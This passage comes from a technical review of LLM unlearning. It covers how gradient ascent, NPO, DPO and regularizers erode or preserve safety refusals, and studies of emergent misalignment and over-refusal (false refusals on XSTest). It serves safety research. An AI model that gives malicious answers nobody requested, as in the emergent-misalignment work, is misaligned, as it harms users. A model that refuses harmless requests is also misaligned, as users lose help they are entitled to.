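| 0.4 | 64% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 1% |

Gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and ordinary training on compliance all move the two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions, so any of them that takes the first prompt from 95% to 5% has the same effect on the second prompt. A retain term that includes refusals from other domains can counteract the spread. Mushtaq and colleagues recovered part of the loss this way.

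Real training changes many layers, and a real model has many ways to refuse or comply, so methods can differ more than they do in the simplified model. The simplified model also suggests that weak refusals disappear first. Mistral's privacy refusals fit that pattern, but its bias score fell from 96.5% to 39.5% while its toxicity score barely changed, so initial strength isn't enough to predict the loss. Mushtaq and colleagues found that the extent of the spread roughly matched how similar the domains' internal states were.

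### Four update rules on refusal text

In *Refusal Is Not an Option*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied all four main update rules to refusal text. They found that DPO and NPO damaged safety training the most, while task-vector subtraction generally damaged it the least. Gradient ascent often made one of the two models produce broken text. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the stability ranking. A model that still writes fluently after losing its refusals can help with a dangerous request, whereas gradient ascent can destroy both the refusal and the answer that would replace it. Ilharco and colleagues found that subtraction tends to be weak on behaviour that a model already shows strongly, and refusing is such a behaviour in a safety-trained model. The simplified model compares rules at the same amount of forgetting, but in practice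 they also differ in how much forgetting they cause.

### Is this "emergent misalignment"?

Mushtaq and colleagues call the loss of refusals in other domains "emergent misalignment". The term comes from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Narrow training had broad effects in both cases, but losing refusals is different from giving malicious answers.

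In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The model then gave more misaligned answers to eight harmless questions, but they saw no strong effect on its responses to a standard set of harmful requests. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly means answering harmless questions harmfully, and leaves responses to harmful questions largely unchanged.

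Most of Mushtaq and colleagues' results do not fit that definition. A model that explains an attack when a user asks for one has lost a refusal, but it is still doing what the user wants. A misaligned model in Betley and colleagues' sense introduces harm that nobody asked for. A developer who expects one of these failures could easily choose tests that miss the other.

The bias results come closest to the original meaning, because the model blames a member of one religion without evidence even though nobody instructs it to be prejudiced. A simpler explanation is that the correct reply, that the text doesn't settle the question, is a way of declining to answer, so training against refusals may have suppressed it too. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could ask the unlearned models open, harmless questions and count how often they give malicious answers. Mushtaq and colleagues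 did not include such a test.

Emergent misalignment also depends on details of the training data that have little to do with harm. Rao and colleagues alternated between training a model on bad financial advice and training it on good advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to repair the model, and it then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the repaired model became misaligned again, so the apparent resistance had come largely from answer length. They accept that emergent misalignment exists but dispute that it is as robust as earlier work suggested.

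Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of the training data but kept its content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

They also found that misalignment was strongest on prompts close to the training data. For each test prompt, they measured the distance between its internal state in the original model and the average state for the training prompts, then compared that distance with how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that every increase in distance came with a less evil answer. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the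 layer with the strongest correlation, but the negative relationship appeared across many layers.

Li, Dai and colleagues use these results to argue against the idea that narrow training gives a model a general evil persona. When they instructed models to act evil, the link with distance was inconsistent and close to zero on average. Models trained on different data also did not always share one internal direction for misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

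Their experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not directly test unlearning, but they suggest checks that Mushtaq and colleagues' experiment lacks. The cybersecurity and physical-safety prompts differ in format as well as subject, and either difference could explain why one forget set did more damage than the other. The comparison between NPO and fine-tuning also uses refusals written by the model under test for one method and answers written by a different model for the other, without matching their length or style. Rewriting the cybersecurity prompts as varied everyday questions and repeating the experiment would show how much of the narrower spread came from the prompts' format.

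These problems affect the explanation more than the basic finding. Both models lost refusals outside the target domain, and a 57-point drop is too large to dismiss as noise. "Loss of refusals beyond the target domain" describes this without implying that the models acquired malicious aims, which nobody measured.

### Checking the forget set and testing other domains

A developer who collects "harmful answers" from a safety-trained model can also include refusals in the forget set by accident, much as refusals entered the preference data of Razin and colleagues. Unlearning these refusals may weaken the behaviour the developer wants to strengthen.

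Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" will find many of these examples, but it will miss a warning never to put a fork in a socket or a statement that the evidence is unclear. A human or automatic reviewer has to consider how each answer responds to its prompt. In a privacy request, the developer can usually drop the refusals from the forget set and still unlearn the private facts.

When the developer wants fewer refusals on one topic, tests on that topic cannot show whether refusals on other topics have survived. Mushtaq and colleagues recommend safety tests across a broad range of domains. Their results also show why the developer should look at each domain separately. After Mistral unlearned its cybersecurity refusals, it lost an average of only 6.4 points across the other six domains, but it lost 30 points in physical safety. Tests limited to bias, toxicity and privacy would have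 found almost no loss.

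## Regularizers and what they protect

A regularizer is added to an unlearning method to limit the method's effects outside the forget set. Some regularizers add a term to the loss, while others adjust the direction of each update or restrict which weights it can change. Nearly all of them use a sample of data to define what to protect, and that sample seldom includes refusals. When Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals to the retain set, they recovered many, but not all, of the refusals that unlearning had removed.

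### Three additions to the loss

The simplest retain term is ordinary training on the retain set. Its combination with gradient ascent goes by the name of gradient difference:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, made a small Llama model forget ten TOFU authors. Plain gradient ascent reduced the model's utility from 0.60 to zero, while gradient difference, which adds a retain term, reduced it only to 0.52. But forget quality was about $10^{-119}$ with both methods, because the retain term doesn't stop ascent from overshooting on the forget set.

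A KL penalty has a different aim. Let $p_j$ be the model's current probability for token $j$, $q_j$ the reference model's probability, and $y$ the next token in the retained answer. The gradients with respect to the logit of token $j$ are

$$\text{ordinary loss: } p_j - \mathbb{1}[j=y], \qquad \text{KL penalty: } p_j - q_j$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and the penalty is written with the reference model first. Ordinary training keeps pushing the correct token towards 100%. The KL penalty holds every token at its original probability, so it preserves the reference model's faults as well as its strengths. If the reference model refuses a harmless question about killing weeds 40% of the time, a KL penalty on that question keeps the rate near 40%, whereas training on a helpful answer lowers it. The penalty's gradient is also zero at the first step,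 when the two models are identical, so it can only correct damage that has already begun.

The random-answer mismatch of Yao and colleagues applies to the forget prompts themselves:

$$L_{\text{mis}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\;y'\sim D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

This term doesn't compare the model's behaviour on any other prompt with its earlier behaviour, and in MUBENCH it did not reduce the false refusals that gradient ascent caused in LLaMA-2-Chat.

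### What the model should stay close to

If earlier fine-tuning had already weakened the reference model's refusals, a KL penalty preserves the weakened version.

The timing of the reference also matters when a developer tries to make unlearning last. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) propose Update-Matched Unlearning, which trains an unlearned model to resist relearning. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the forgotten answers and add the resulting weight change Δ to the model. They then train the model to keep the answers suppressed despite this change, while a KL penalty keeps its behaviour on the retain set close to a reference.

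The reference can be the unlearned model without Δ or the same model with Δ added. If $q_0$ and $q_\Delta$ are the probabilities from these two references, the gradients of the two penalties differ by one term:

$$\nabla L_{\text{old}} = \nabla L_{\text{match}} + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\Big[\sum_j (q_{\Delta,j} - q_{0,j})\log p_j\Big]$$

Suppose the fine-tuning raises the probability of a correct retained answer from 0.5 to 0.7. The old reference pulls it back towards 0.5, as if the improvement were damage. The matched reference has changed in the same way, so it leaves the improvement alone.

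The table shows results for a Llama model that had forgotten two TOFU authors. The relearning score measures how well the model reproduces forgotten answers after retraining on a tenth of the forget set. The last column shows the model's accuracy after fine-tuning on a new task, sorting news articles by topic.

| | Relearning score | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4 | 82.0% |
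| Old reference | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Old reference, a tenth of the weight | 44.1 | 81.4% |
| Matched reference | 25.0 | 85.2% |

Both references roughly halve relearning, but the old one makes the model worse at learning anything new. Lowering the penalty's weight restores most of that ability but removes almost all the protection.

Li, Tao and colleagues measured relearning and new-task learning, but not refusals. The matched reference could be the worse choice for preserving refusals. If the recorded fine-tuning also erodes refusals, the matched reference loses them too, and the penalty treats that change as ordinary learning.

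Some methods don't use a reference model. In *EvoMU*, a language model writes candidate unlearning losses, the software trains a model with each, and the next round builds on the best candidates. The best losses differed between benchmarks, and many had no reference-model term. The search ranks candidates by the average of a forgetting score and a utility score. Neither score measures refusals, so the search could still select a loss that destroyed them.

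### Projecting out the conflict

Instead of adding a second loss and hoping that the two balance, a developer can remove the harmful part of each forget update. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU* (gradient rectified unlearning), start from the gradients of the forget loss, $g_f$, and the retain loss, $g_r$. As with the G-effect, a step along $-g$ raises the retain loss if $g \cdot g_r$ is negative. GRU therefore uses the update closest to $g_f$ for which this product is not negative:

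$$\tilde g = g_f + \frac{\max(-g_f\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

If the two gradients conflict, GRU removes the conflicting component, so the remaining update is orthogonal to $g_r$. Otherwise, it leaves the update unchanged.

For example, if a model has only two weights, with $g_f = (2, 1)$ and $g_r = (-1, 1)$, the dot product is −1 and the squared length of $g_r$ is 2, so GRU adds half of $g_r$ to $g_f$ and gets $\tilde g = (1.5, 1.5)$. The table shows the approximate change in each loss for η = 0.1. The last three rows each assume a different gradient for the loss on refusals of dangerous requests, which are not in the retain set.

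| Loss | Its gradient | Change, plain update | Change, projected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget loss | (2, 1) | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Retain loss | (−1, 1) | +0.10 | 0 |
| Refusal loss, unrelated to the retain loss | (−1, −1) | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Refusal loss, partly aligned with it | (−1, 0) | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Refusal loss, partly opposed to it | (0, −1) | +0.10 | +0.15 |

The projection protects the retain set completely and reduces forgetting by only a tenth. Its effect on refusals depends on the angle between their gradient and $g_r$. If the two are orthogonal, the projection makes no difference to refusals, and if they are opposed, it makes the damage worse. In a model with billions of weights, unrelated gradients are probably close to orthogonal, so a retain set without refusals carries little information about safety, and the projection should leave most of the damage to refusals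 in place.

Adding refusals to the retain set may not be enough if the method averages the retain gradients. Suppose half the retain set has the gradient (−1, 1) and the other half consists of refusals with the gradient (−1, −1). The average is (−1, 0), and the projected update is (0, 1). This update raises the loss on refusals by 0.10, but the average loss doesn't change because the loss on the first half falls by 0.10. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) projects each update away from the whole space spanned by the retain gradients, which avoids this problem for every example whose gradient is in that space. In the two-weight model, that would leave no update. A real model has far more directions to update in, but each protected direction still removes some of the available updates.

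Projection has been tested on the standard benchmarks. On ten TOFU authors, GRU raised the logarithm of gradient ascent's forget quality from −16.93 to −3.52, which still leaves forget quality below the 0.05 threshold. The projection calculation is exact only for very small steps, so GRU caps the length of each update. GRU also has to estimate $g_r$ from small batches, so it averages $g_r$ over recent ones.

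Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on the quality of the retain data, and they point out that TOFU's retained authors represent only a small part of what a model should keep. They also propose a version that needs no retain set. It computes a task vector for each forget example and adjusts the vector to spare the other forget examples. On ten authors, this version kept a utility of 0.53, compared with zero for plain subtraction. However, it uses forget examples in place of a retain set, and these have even less to do with refusals.

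Newer methods choose their samples in much the same way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) protects data related to the forget set, such as other invented authors or harmless academic texts, together with general text from Wikipedia. A sample like this can be too narrow without lowering general scores much. In *RA$^2$* (2026), cutting the retain set from 500 Wikipedia texts to 25, each repeated more often, caused no steady decline in MMLU, which was 56.6% with 500 texts and 56.0% with 25.

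### BLUR puts forgetting first

Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, BLUR (bi-level unlearning), gives priority to forgetting. It treats unlearning as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta} L_r(\theta), \qquad \Theta = \arg\min_\theta L_f(\theta)$$

BLUR looks for the model that retains the most among all those that forget as well as possible. The paper illustrates this with a single parameter θ, a forget loss of $|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|$, which is lowest everywhere between −1 and 1, and a retain loss of $(\theta-2)^2$. The solution is θ = 1, the point in that range closest to 2. Minimizing an ordinary weighted sum of the two losses gives θ = 1.5 if the forget loss has a weight of 0.5, but it also gives θ = 1 for any weight of at least 1. In this example, BLUR's two-level problem mainly saves the developer from finding a suitable weight.

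For a language model, BLUR approximates the solution by trimming the retain gradient instead of the forget gradient:

$$u = \gamma\, g_f + g_r - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_f\|^2}\,g_f$$

The last two terms are the part of $g_r$ orthogonal to $g_f$, and γ sets how strong the forgetting is. In NPO runs on BBC news, the cosine between the two gradients was usually negative, so adding them without this projection would have slowed the forgetting.

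BLUR improves on the methods it builds on. When the task was to forget 20 TOFU authors, it raised NPO's forget quality from 0.08 to 0.91 and its utility from 0.51 to 0.55. On WMDP, BLUR with RMU's losses lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 26.9%, compared with 31.2% for RMU, and its MMLU score was almost the same.

BLUR puts forgetting before retention, which is the wrong order for a developer who wants to keep refusals. In the two-weight model, if the retain set consists only of refusals with the gradient (−1, −1), GRU's update is (0.5, −0.5). This leaves the refusal loss unchanged but achieves only a tenth of the forgetting of an unprotected update. BLUR's update with γ = 1 is (2.2, 0.6). It achieves all of that forgetting but raises the refusal loss by 0.28, only slightly less than the 0.30 without protection. Reisizadeh and colleagues mention that retention could come first,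 but they found this a poor choice on the datasets they tried, which don't test refusals.

### DualOptim+ and separate memories

Forgetting and retaining can also interfere with each other through the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Common optimizers update the weights using a running average of recent gradients, called momentum. If training alternates between forget batches and retain batches, a retain step still includes some of the previous forget gradients.

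One remedy is to keep two separate averages, but then neither objective benefits from directions that suit both. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, combine a shared average $B$ with a separate correction for each objective. For a forget batch, the rules are

$$\Delta_f \leftarrow \beta\Delta_f + (1-\beta)(g_f - B), \qquad B \leftarrow \beta B + (1-\beta)\,g_f$$

and the optimizer moves the weights along $B + \Delta_f$, apart from some rescaling. Here β sets how slowly the averages change. Retain batches update $B$ in the same way but have their own correction, $\Delta_r$. When the two gradients agree, the corrections shrink to zero and the method works like a single shared average. When the gradients oppose each other, $B$ can shrink towards zero, which leaves two nearly separate averages.

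On TOFU, most of the benefit came from alternating the batches. When Llama 2 was trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about 20 authors, its utility was 57% with a summed loss, 74% with alternating batches and one average, and 75% with DualOptim+.

Zhong and colleagues also applied the method to safety training. They took a Llama 3 chat model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and trained it on 2,000 safety examples and 20,000 Alpaca instructions. They call the safety examples the forget set, although the model is learning them.

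| | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Average utility | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 46.4% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| Summed loss | 96.5% | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| Alternating batches, one average | 97.9% | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| Two separate averages | 97.6% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| DualOptim+ | 97.4% | 32.8% | 28.1% |

Zhong and colleagues say that DualOptim+ mitigates exaggerated safety. It does better than the two other alternating methods, but no better than plain training on the summed loss. With every version, the model went from refusing almost no safe prompts to refusing more than a quarter of them. This suggests that the data mattered much more than the optimizer, since ordinary instructions include few harmless questions that sound dangerous.

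### Limits on weights and internal states

Other methods restrict what an update can change inside the model. RMU's retain term, for example, keeps internal states on retained text close to their original values. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, freeze weights instead. They score each weight $w$ by how much it matters for Alpaca instructions,

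$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

and then run gradient ascent on harmful answers without changing the highest-scoring weights. They also stop the forget loss from falling below a set limit. Against one kind of jailbreak, freezing 80% worked best on Llama 2. Unlearning only in layers 8 to 12 made the model more than four times as safe by their measure, while average accuracy fell by only about 0.15%. A weight that matters mainly for refusals may get a low score on ordinary instructions, though, and so remain free to change.

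Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, add a second restriction. They argue that unlearning often hides harmful knowledge by turning unrelated weights into suppressors, which later fine-tuning easily disables. Their method multiplies the forget update for each weight by two factors:

$$M_1 = \frac{1}{1+\alpha f}, \qquad M_2 = \frac{1}{1+\beta h}$$

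The first depends on $f$, the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on retained data are to that weight. The second depends on $h$, which is 1 if the weight did not contribute to the harmful answer and 0 if it did. With the chosen β = 20, a weight that did not contribute gets less than 5% of its normal update.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B refused jailbreak prompts after unlearning and after subsequent retraining on part of the forget set. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) is an earlier method that removes common features of the model's internal states from each update.

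| | Refused after unlearning | Refused after retraining | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.6% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| CIR | 90.5% | 89.5% | 58.0% |
| Both factors | 91.0% | 88.6% | 58.3% |
| Without $M_1$ | 84.7% | 83.4% | 55.7% |
| Without $M_2$ | 90.5% | 81.2% | 58.5% |

The second factor makes little difference at first but preserves refusals through retraining, as the theory predicts. CIR achieves about the same result without it. On Llama 3, dual-constrained erasure raised the refusal rate from 79.6% to 93.9%, and the rate was still 91.7% after retraining.

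These rates probably include replies that aren't refusals. The test counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "However", "illegal" and "It's important to", so a harmful answer with a warning attached would count. A separate grader did find the replies much less harmful, with the average score for Qwen falling from 2.67 to 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. Li, Li and colleagues did not test for false refusals. These rose sharply in MUBENCH when unlearning made LLaMA-2-Chat refuse more, so a refusal rate above 90% is hard to judge without that test.

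### Adding refusals to the retain set

The experiment by Mushtaq and colleagues is the most direct test of protecting refusals with a retain term. After unlearning refusals about physical safety had weakened refusals in other domains, they repeated the training with a combined loss:

$$L(\theta) = w_1 L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) - w_2\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The retain set contained refusals from the other domains in equal proportions, plus ordinary Alpaca examples to keep the model from refusing everything. The experiments used one, two and three retained examples per forget example, and the results reported are the best of the three. As before, the bias and toxicity figures are the share of replies free of either.

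| | Mistral, original | Unlearned | With retained refusals | Qwen, original | Unlearned | With retained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% | 98.0% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% | 93.0% | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 100% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 100% | 71.0% | 83.0% |
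| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| XSTest refusals | 42.0% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 10.5% | 18.0% |

Across the six domains outside the target, the retained refusals restored an average of 63% of the loss in Mistral and 38% in Qwen. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, but its bias score regained less than a third of what it had lost.

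The same retain set worked better when Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals by ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers. Mistral's average over the six domains ended above its original level, and Qwen regained 79% of its loss. One possible reason is that NPO directly lowers the probability of refusal phrases that are also used in other domains, so the forget loss and the retain term push the probability of those phrases in opposite directions. Fine-tuning on harmful answers raises the probability of compliance on the target topic and never trains directly against those phrases. However, Qwen lost more general knowledge with this method, scoring 63.0% on MMLU against 70.2% for the repaired NPO model.

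The retain set included refusals from every domain in the test, so the experiment shows how well sampled domains recover but not whether protection extends to unsampled ones. Leaving one domain out of the retain set would test this.

### When the retain term cancels the forgetting

A retain term can also protect too much and limit unlearning. When the forget and retain gradients conflict, GRU's projected update makes $1-c^2$ times as much progress on the forget loss as the plain update, where $c$ is the cosine between the gradients. That is 91% of the progress at a cosine of −0.3, 36% at −0.8, 10% at −0.95, and none at −1, where the gradients point in opposite directions. A heavily weighted retain loss or KL penalty has a similar effect, because training settles where the two gradients balance, which may be close to the original model.

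This is most likely when the retained examples closely resemble the forgotten ones. In a mild case, shown in the table, Mistral's physical-safety refusals rose from 36.6% to 40.9% when the retain set included refusals from other domains. The knowledge-holes study found a more severe case, in which training that restored answers to harmless questions also brought back harmful replies.

Leaving out examples similar to the forget set isn't a good solution, because unlearning damages those most. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how far each retained example was from the forget set in the model's internal states and found that answer quality dropped most for the closest ones. Its method therefore samples those examples more often. If the forget set contained harmful answers, the closest examples would include borderline questions, which are harmless but sound dangerous. If it contained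 biographies, the closest examples would be other biographies, so the sampling would still miss refusals of dangerous requests.

A narrow test can miss a failure to forget. Peleg and colleagues evaluated models that seemed to forget and retain well on an existing benchmark. When they asked more varied questions, they found that some models had forgotten little or nothing. They also found damage to knowledge the models should have kept.

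### Refusals, borderline prompts or both

A retain set containing only refusals protects against losing refusals but may teach the model to refuse more often in general. Borderline prompts with helpful answers carry the opposite risk, since they train the model to comply with requests that closely resemble dangerous ones. Including both gives the model examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer.

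The evidence for using both comes from safety training, not unlearning. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains models to refuse particular kinds of political requests. Some of its examples are pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one requesting a factual explanation and the other an argument for a position. Adding these pairs sharply reduced false refusals near the boundary, while the model still refused most of the prompts it should.

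The wording of the retained refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety examples that state a refusal, give the reasons against helping, or do both. Across four model families, models trained only on the reasons answered far more harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but still rarely complied with harmful ones. A developer could therefore retain explanations of why a request is dangerous instead of stock refusals such as "I can't help with that".

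The best mix of borderline prompts and refusals depends on the forget set. Unlearning harmful answers tends to make a model with strong safety training refuse more, so borderline prompts are more urgent to add. When the model is unlearning refusals on one topic, the mix needs refusals from other topics. The effect on refusals of unlearning private or copyrighted text is largely unmeasured, so adding a few examples of both would be an easy precaution.

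The two kinds of example may also need different retain losses. A KL penalty is reasonable for refusals that the original model already gives reliably. For borderline prompts that the original model wrongly refuses, ordinary training on a helpful answer is better, because a KL penalty would preserve the refusal.

Even examples in the retain set aren't fully protected. Singh and colleagues tested their model on 400 questions from its own retain set, each in ten wordings. The model gave a refusal-style answer 3.4% of the time, and for about 12% of the questions, at least one wording produced a refusal or broken refusal text. A developer who adds borderline prompts to the retain set should therefore test them in several wordings, and also test prompts outside the set.

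## What the results say about the geometry of safety training

Researchers often explain damage to refusals in terms of the geometry of safety training, which can refer to either weight space or activation space. In weight space, each point is a complete set of the model's weights, and the geometry describes which weight changes alter refusals fastest. In activation space, each point is the internal state that the model computes for one prompt at one layer, and the geometry describes how the states for refused prompts differ from those for answered ones. For Llama-3-8B, weight space has about 8 billion dimensions and activation space has 4,096. Unlearning updates the weights, which also changes the activations, but a finding about directions in one space is only indirect evidence about the other.

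### Length, overlap and curvature

Let $L_s(\theta)$ be the model's prediction loss on refusals of dangerous requests, and suppose that unlearning moves the weights a distance $\ell$ in a direction $u$ of length 1. For a small enough move, the approximation used earlier for task vectors becomes

$$L_s(\theta_{\text{ref}}+\ell u) - L_s(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \approx \ell\, g\cdot u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell^2\, u^\top H u$$

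where $g$ is the gradient of $L_s$ before unlearning and $H$ holds its second derivatives. The damage to refusals depends on the length of the update, its overlap with the safety gradient, $g\cdot u$, and the curvature along it, $\kappa = u^\top H u$.

The overlap can be negative, and a short update then strengthens refusals. If $g\cdot u = -a$, with $a$ and κ positive, the loss falls until the update reaches a length of $a/\kappa$, then rises and passes its starting value at $2a/\kappa$. This may explain how gradient ascent on harmful answers can first make a model refuse more and, if training continues, make it output gibberish. Measuring false refusals requires a separate loss, computed on helpful answers to harmless requests, because an update can lower one loss while raising the other.

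When a model has learned its refusals almost perfectly, the gradient $g$ is close to zero and the curvature term dominates. The table shows the case where the gradient is zero and the curvature is 100 in one sharp direction and 1 in every other.

| Length of update | Share of squared length in the sharp direction | Rise in refusal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.50 |
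| 1.0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 5.45 |

A rise of 0.5 multiplies the probability of a typical refusal by about 0.6. A short update along the sharp direction causes that much damage, and so does an update ten times as long that avoids that direction completely. A drop in refusals alone is therefore not enough to identify which kind of update caused it.

### The four update rules compared

Existing studies supply only some of the quantities in this formula.

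| | Length of update | Overlap with the safety gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Grows steadily (proved for a simple classifier) | Measured for retained facts, but not for refusals |
| NPO | Grows ever more slowly (same proof) | Same sign as gradient ascent for each example (follows from the formula) |
| DPO | Growth slows as the replacement becomes more likely (follows from the formula) | Depends on the replacement answer (inferred from changes in refusals) |
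| Task-vector subtraction | Set by the scale α | Cosines measured between image tasks and between robot skills, but not with safety training |

The table has no column for curvature because none of the experiments described so far on these rules measured the curvature of the refusal loss along the update.

The closest measurement of overlap is the G-effect, the same kind of dot product for a different loss. Wang and colleagues computed it for retained TOFU data under gradient ascent. The harm was greatest in the early layers, but the effect also stayed large in the output layer after it had faded elsewhere. Refusals could therefore be vulnerable in either the early layers or the output layer.

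Gradient ascent and NPO probably differ largely because they move the model's parameters different distances. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code, running both methods at the same learning rates. At the lowest rate, gradient ascent cut accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the forget set and 11.5 on the retain set. NPO cut each by less than 3, so it did less damage but also much less forgetting. *IMU* (2025), which proposes another way of weighting forget examples, derives a worst-case limit on how far the parameters can drift under each method. That limit depends directly on the weight given to each example, although the paper warns that the result doesn't rank the methods by speed.

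### Are there a few sharp directions?

The idea that safety depends on a small part of weight space goes back at least to 2024, when Wei and colleagues found that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* why ordinary fine-tuning would affect such a small part of weight space.

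They assume that the safety-trained model already gives every desired answer with exactly the right probability. The gradient $g$ is then zero, and $H$ equals the Fisher information matrix

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big]$$

averaged over the model's own answers. If refusals depend on ten sharp directions among 8 billion, a random update puts only about a billionth of its squared length into them, so it should be almost harmless. Yet training on harmless data often weakens refusals.

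Springer and colleagues' explanation is that the path of training bends. If $q$ is the gradient of the new task's loss, then after a short time $t$ the weights have moved by about

$$-t\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,(\nabla q)\,q$$

Even if $q$ has no component in the sharp directions, the second term can have one. The distance moved along the sharp directions then grows as $t^2$. Since the damage grows as the square of that distance, it grows as $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. When $q$ points partly into the sharp directions from the start, doubling the time multiplies the damage by only 4, though the damage starts sooner. A projection that a developer calculates once, before training, would not account for the bending. GRU recalculates its projection during training, but only with respect to the retain set.

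Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable, which goes beyond their evidence. The proof covers only early training and assumes that the training path bends towards the sharp directions with some minimum strength. They did not measure that strength, because the calculation takes too much computing power for a large model. Their results also include exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B had a harmfulness score of 1.11 on a scale from 1 to 5 before fine-tuning, and 1.10 after they trained small added matrices on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

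They measured how far each update moved the weights along the sharp directions by calculating $d^\top F d$ for the weight change $d$ on a compressed version of the weights. When they trained all the weights, bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, and most harmless datasets scored much lower. However, a set of 100 Alpaca instructions that raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70 didn't clearly stand out, and the score didn't track harmfulness when they trained only added matrices. The score also quadruples when the update doubles in length, so a high score may just reflect a longer update.

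In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how curvature changes during fine-tuning. In their starting Llama model, the sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature on refusals, compared with 27% on science questions. Further safety training cut the refusal curvature to about a hundredth of its previous value in most layers. When they then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, curvature on refusals rose 11-fold in one part of the last layer, and the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 0% to 60%. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training routes harmful requests to refusals through a few directions near the output, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing.

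The curvature estimate depends on how likely the model is to give a fixed refusal, because it uses the gradient of that refusal's log-probability. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient on its own logit is $1-p$, so the token contributes $(1-p)^2$ to the estimate. That is 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.81 when $p$ is 0.1. Safety training that makes refusals likely will therefore lower the estimate, and fine-tuning that makes them unlikely will raise it. Some of the 11-fold rise may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. This doesn't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter, so the effect may still be localized to the last layers.

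The damage was also less specific to safety than the routing account suggests. The same 100 examples lowered the Llama model's MMLU score from 63% to 47%. Qwen2.5-7B fits the routing account better, since its MMLU score fell only from 74% to 69% while unsafe answers rose from 0% to 67.5%.

### Safety in shared weights

Refusals could depend on a few sharp directions that other abilities also use. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models for directions in weight space that serve only safety. They found the main directions of the weight change produced by safety training and projected later updates onto them.

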